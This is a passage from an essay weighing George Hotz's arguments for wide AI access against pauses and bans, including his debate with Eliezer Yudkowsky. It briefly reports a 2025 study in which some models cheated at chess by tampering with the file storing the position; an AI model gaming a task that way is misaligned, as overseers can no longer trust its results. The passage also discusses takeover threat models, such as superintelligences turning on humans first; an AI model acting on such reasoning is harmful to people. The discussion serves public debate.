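Other readers doubted that a regulator could tell an AI chip from a gaming chip. One wrote that uranium enrichment is unlike anything consumers do, whereas AI chips are better versions of something billions of people own. Defenders of limits answered that the industry already builds specialised chips, that training without them costs around ten times as much, and that laws draw arbitrary lines all the time. A sceptic predicted that manufacturers would design chips to fall just outside the law, so regulators would have to keep widening it.

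The tinybox is a difficult case for defenders of compute limits. Hotz was leaning towards building it from six AMD gaming cards, so a law about AI chips would not have covered it. On paper, eight of those cards match an H100 for roughly a quarter of the price. They lack the H100's fast connections, so a rule about connection speed might restrain frontier training without restricting desktop computers. But the sceptic's prediction fits what happened when the American export rules of 2022 included a test of this kind. Nvidia promptly sold China a version of its chip with slower connections, and a year later the government dropped the test.

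### The Oregon building

Hotz may be going into the cloud business himself. According to TBPN Digest's *Recursive self-improvement is the new AGI* (2026), he was raising $20 million in March 2026, partly to buy an $11.5 million building in Oregon with five megawatts of power. He planned to fill it with 3,000 AMD cards in 520 tinyboxes (though at six cards each, 3,000 would fill only 500). He would then sell the output of AI models through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between competing hosts, with a target of $600,000 a month. He was counting on cheap cards and electricity to make him very hard to undercut.

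Hotz, not the customers of this business, would own the off switch. The idea is less of a reversal than it looks, because on Latent Space in 2023 he had already imagined a network where idle tinyboxes would earn money by running models for other people. He said the server would be his, even though the device belonged to the buyer. The company would hold a key for each box and permanently ban any box that sent false results.

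He could also argue that OpenRouter is not the kind of cloud he objected to. If he shut down the building, a customer could get the same open model from another host the same day, so the market is close to the 50 competing suppliers he wanted. The 520 boxes would also be far less than 20% of the world's compute. But a government that wanted to restrict access would find one five-megawatt building in Oregon much more easily than 520 machines in separate homes.

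## Why does he think wide access is safer than a pause?

Hotz prefers wide access to a pause because he doubts that a pause would ever bind everyone. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he considered three outcomes: nobody has powerful AI, a trusted few have it, or everybody has it. He was willing to defend the argument that nobody should have it, but when he said which future scared him more, he compared only the other two and found wide access much less frightening. A few minutes later, he gave a reason for leaving out the first outcome, saying that unless you give AI to everybody, the bad people will get it, because they are the ones who get power.

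On this view, a pause that is meant to stop everyone ends up leaving AI to a trusted few. Whether that happens would depend largely on who is exempt. A pause that let armies and intelligence agencies continue their work would be close to what Hotz fears most. He told Fridman that American agencies already manipulate people on Twitter, and that their strength is endurance rather than clever technology. He said he could find a flaw in a web browser himself, but could not exploit it slowly and steadily for five years.

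A halt with no exemptions would need someone to enforce it against governments. When Hotz debated Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, Yudkowsky confirmed that he wanted international control of AI chips, and both agreed that this sounded terrifying. Yudkowsky still wants it because he expects everyone to die without it.

Hotz also doubts that anyone could shut AI down, as his remarks about Google's chief executive show. Yet he told Yudkowsky that the date of superintelligence matters because people would then know when to shut it down. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if shareholders would sack any executive who switched off a profitable product, ten years' warning would not help that executive much.

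### Good people with good machines

Hotz's case for giving AI to everybody starts from the claim that people are responsible for the harm it does. He told Fridman that if an AI writes viruses, a human told it to, and he dismissed the idea of a machine rebelling as B-movie science fiction. This is too simple. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told several models to beat a strong chess engine, and some of them cheated without being told to, by tampering with the file that stored the position. This was far from rebellion, but the fault lay in the model, so everyone with a copy would have had it too.

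Hotz also agreed with Fridman's suggestion that if everyone gets a powerful technology, the good guys will outnumber and overpower the bad guys, and said that anyone who believes in democracy must believe this too. He argued that a small group given AI might turn out to be bad people, while giving it to everybody certainly gives it to more good people than bad. He also expects the small group to be worse than average. He had judged 95% of hackers good and 5% bad, and found the reverse in business, though he admitted that the hackers may have just been more like him.

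Having mostly good owners does little to protect people if one bad owner can do enormous damage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people own an AI that could cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it that way. The chance that at least one of them does is 63%. With ten million owners, it is above 99.99%. A small group with a 50% chance of causing the same catastrophe would be less dangerous than either. Hotz therefore needs to explain how the good owners would stop the bad ones, as well as why they would outnumber them. If the other owners could stop 99 attempts in 100, the risk with a million owners would fall to about 1%.

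Hotz thinks AI can defend against AI. When Fridman pointed out that a small group controls nuclear weapons, Hotz answered that "a nuclear weapon is not a defense against a nuclear weapon". He imagined an intelligence agency sending a thousand bots to change his mind on Twitter, while a powerful AI on his own computer recognised each attempt and filtered it out. He called this a firewall for the mind and said he would pay a great deal for one.

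Hotz's own figures make that defence look difficult. Elsewhere in the interview he predicted a video feed so good that nobody could look away. He said about one humanity's worth of intelligence makes today's videos, and once a hundred humanities make them, "you're done". A hundred humanities would provide a hundred people's worth of computing power for each of eight billion viewers, while a tinybox has about a twenty-seventh of one person's. Filtering may be easier than persuading, but it would have to be about 2,700 times easier to make up the difference. On Latent Space he proposed a cruder defence of charging a dollar for every email. He said his friends wouldn't care, but spammers would. This doesn't need any AI and might well work better than the firewall.

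Finally, Hotz argues that no single AI can dominate if everybody has one. He had in mind the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns the world into paperclips because it has no other goal. He told Fridman that AI safety researchers would "build the exact thing they fear" by insisting on one model that they control. On Latent Space he compared the paperclip maximiser to cancer and said that cancer doesn't win, but cancer does kill many patients.

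### Does he think AI will kill us?

Hotz has given several answers. According to a 2016 speaker biography published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, he thought humanity had "about 19 years left on this planet", or until 2035. In 2023 he gave Fridman a qualified yes, but within minutes he was predicting the end of everything we call society, but not of the species. He thought the survivors would live rather like the Amish, with strong taboos against technology, and the AIs would probably die out because robots cannot reproduce without a chip factory.

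On the Latent Space podcast, Hotz took back his earlier yes, and in the next sentence he said there was "a decent chance that AI kills 95% of us", which would leave about 400 million people alive. Two months later he told Yudkowsky that his actual worry was that AI would give people everything they had ever wanted.

Hotz's 2023 answers are more consistent than they sound. He thinks extinction is very hard to bring about, but that something terrible short of it is quite possible. He still opposes a pause, though plenty of people would want one on those odds, because he expects the deaths to come from companies or governments whose aims differ from yours, and he thinks a pause would strengthen them. But he also told Fridman that people might amuse themselves to death, staring at an endless feed and forgetting to eat. Wide access does nothing to prevent that and might speed it up, through products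 like the AI girlfriends Hotz says his third company will make.

### The debate with Yudkowsky

At the start of the debate, Hotz conceded that an AI could improve itself and that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. He denied that an AI on a server farm could suddenly become powerful enough to kill everyone with diamond nanobots, which he called an extraordinary claim. Yudkowsky replied that his argument required only a large enough gap between the AIs and humans, not that kind of speed.

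Hotz kept returning to timing. He said a politician would act differently depending on whether superintelligence was one, ten or a thousand years away, and that a longer wait would leave time to solve alignment. Yudkowsky laughed at this, because he had seen the people working on alignment and did not expect them to solve it. He also thought it was much easier to predict where AI would end up than when it would get there. Hotz then said there would be no superintelligence within ten years, and that fifty years would not surprise him.

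When asked how he knew, Hotz cited his 2015 prediction that there would be no self-driving cars for ten years. But five days before the debate, California had allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides around the clock in San Francisco. One viewer, in *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, agreed with Hotz that timing matters but accused him of arguing from ignorance by assuming that an unknown date must be decades off. Miessler, who writes a technology newsletter, took "we have time" to be Hotz's main argument and did not believe it. Still, Miessler could see Yudkowsky being wrong only if AI's rise was gradual, with early warnings.

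Hotz several times treated it as agreed that AI would not take off suddenly, but Yudkowsky had not agreed to this. Yudkowsky thought a slow rise would lead to the same outcome. He compared humans to planets, friendly AIs to moons and the most powerful AIs to suns, which outweigh any number of planets and moons. They tested this idea on the 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people voting online. Hotz thought the team would have won with more practice. Yudkowsky answered that no group of humans, however well practised, could beat the chess program Stockfish 15.

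Hotz could have replied that anyone can download Stockfish. Wide access is meant to give people powerful AI in the same way, and this works as long as the public's AI is nearly as good as the best. In late 2026 the best open models are some months behind the best commercial ones, and the leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. A few months may not matter while progress is slow, but they could matter a great deal if AI starts to speed up its own development.

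Hotz also asked why the AIs would unite against humans, when humans mostly fight each other. He said that he would fight back, so an AI that wanted resources would do better to start with Jupiter. Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence would deal with humans first because they could build a rival, and that very intelligent agents would divide resources among themselves rather than waste them on a war.

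In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), was pleased to have found a concrete disagreement about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 point each instead of 3. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent AIs would find a way to cooperate even if they played only once. Hotz is 99% sure that complex systems in the real world could not.

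Yudkowsky's institute had shown that certain simple programs can cooperate by reading each other's source code. Each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will too. Two such programs do cooperate, and a cheat cannot exploit them. Hotz objected that this does not work for programs in general, that nobody could prove such things about a huge neural network, and that he would never show his source code to someone he was negotiating with. Each side could send a simple, readable program to negotiate on its behalf, but would then have to trust the other to honour the result, which is the original problem.

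Hotz has a reasonable case about a game played once, but AIs that share a world would meet repeatedly. Countries keep treaties and companies fix prices without reading each other's minds, because cheating would hurt them later. His pessimism about cooperation is also hard to reconcile with his hopes for the good majority, who would have to work together against any attack too big for one person's firewall.

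Hotz argued that AIs can trust each other's goals only if alignment is solvable, so if it is not solvable, they cannot cooperate against humans. Yudkowsky accepted that alignment is solvable. He thinks a superintelligence could solve it, but that humans won't do so in time.

Neither man's position is reassuring if the AIs do fight. Hotz ended by describing superintelligences in endless conflict over resources and expected to be fine, but civilians rarely do well when great powers fight over the ground they live on. The moderator, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why AIs that had used up the other planets would not come for humans next. Hotz said that it would happen slowly and was a problem for future generations. In a post the next day, he looked forward to an economy that doubles every two years. Such an economy grows a thousandfold in 20 years and a millionfold in 40, so the problem would arrive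 within the lifetimes of many people who were watching.

Yudkowsky also conceded that killing every human with a disease would be difficult, after Hotz pointed out that Covid had not come close to doing so. He said he preferred not to explain other ways to kill everyone, which was responsible but left Hotz with nothing to answer.

### When attack is cheaper than defence

In his reply about nuclear weapons, Hotz accepts that a small group may control a weapon that offers no defence against itself. A good test of his whole case is therefore whether AI does offer such a defence.

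AI helps both attackers and defenders in computer security. Models can now search software for weaknesses and write code to exploit them with little human help, so attackers need less skill and time.

Defenders can use the same models to look for the weaknesses first, or to write a computer-checkable proof that a program has certain security properties. Such a proof can rule out a whole class of attack. But it covers only the properties someone thought to state, and a company network also contains old machines, insecure settings and employees who click on malicious links.

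For now this probably favours attackers, who need only one hole, while defenders have to find the holes, fix them and get everyone to install the fixes. In the long run, proofs could favour defenders. That is a reason to let the people who maintain important software use a new model some months before everyone else, as Anthropic has done with Mythos. Hotz would presumably call these maintainers "trusted authorities", but his argument is about people who keep power permanently, and it is much weaker against a temporary head start.

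Biological threats are a harder case for Hotz's argument. A vaccine takes factories and months of work, neither of which a personal AI at home can supply, whereas a software fix can reach millions of machines overnight. When Fridman worried that a chatbot could help someone build a bomb, Hotz said that a person too stupid to find the instructions would never get hold of the materials, which are "somewhat controlled". That is a fair answer about bombs, but it relies on the government restricting physical goods, and Hotz strongly opposes such restrictions on chips.

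### Three years later

Hotz expected the rise of AI to be "slow and predictable". On geohot he estimated that the world's machines had a combined computing power of 2 zettaflops (a zettaflop is a million petaflops) and its people 160,000 zettaflops. The machines' computing power would have to double about 16 times to catch up. He assumed it would double every four years, which means machines would catch up in the 2080s.

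The computing power of the chips that matter most for AI has grown much faster. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips had been doubling about every ten months. At that pace, 16 doublings take 13 years, which moves the crossover to about 2037. Four years per doubling was far too long, although Hotz was counting every kind of machine, Epoch AI counted only Nvidia's chips, and the trend may not last.

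He also thought physics would slow the machines down, because he believed the brain was already close to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Yudkowsky estimated that the brain was about a million times above the limit. Their disagreement hardly matters for Hotz's argument, since a data centre can use far more power than a brain's 20 watts. A 100-megawatt data centre with chips ten times less efficient than a brain would still do the work of 500,000 brains.

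In 2023 Hotz rated the best coding models as junior engineers. By late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Fortune (2026) reported that by July Sam Altman was already thinking about what comes after superintelligence, though Altman has an obvious interest in saying so. Hotz's ten-year forecast runs until August 2033, so he may still be right about superintelligence itself.

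Hotz was right about the training method. He told Fridman that even GPT-12 would not be as generally intelligent as a human if it only learned to predict text, and that reaching human level would probably take reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in elaborate environments. The leading laboratories moved heavily in that direction from 2024, so if reinforcement learning was what was missing, it arrived early.

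Hotz also wrongly doubted that AIs would use formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check that a program or a proof is correct. Yudkowsky expected they would, but Hotz thought it was harder to search for programs in such languages, and that anyone who writes no bugs is working too slowly and will lose to someone who writes a few. AI systems now produce Lean proofs regularly, which helps his case because software with proofs attached is one of the best hopes for the defence he is counting on.

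### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a much shorter statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, later counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

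*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists an unusual mix of signatories, including Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Steve Bannon, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and the actor Stephen Fry. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed. He did much to put computers in ordinary homes, so it is hard to accuse him of wanting to restrict powerful computers to a few people.

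Hotz has no known response to the statement. It contains no exemptions or licensing requirements, so it is closer than anything Altman proposed to "nobody has it", a position Hotz has said he can respect. It would also not affect the models his customers run. In his debate with Connor Leahy, he had more or less accepted the idea of a very high limit. But the statement does not name an enforcer, and Hotz would surely ask who gets to build superintelligence when the prohibition ends.

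The condition about public support is awkward for him. He defends wide access because he thinks most people are good, and says anyone who believes in democracy must agree. If most people voted to prohibit superintelligence, he would need to explain why he trusts them with the machines but rejects their decision. He could answer that the ban would be enforced by officials, whom he doesn't trust.
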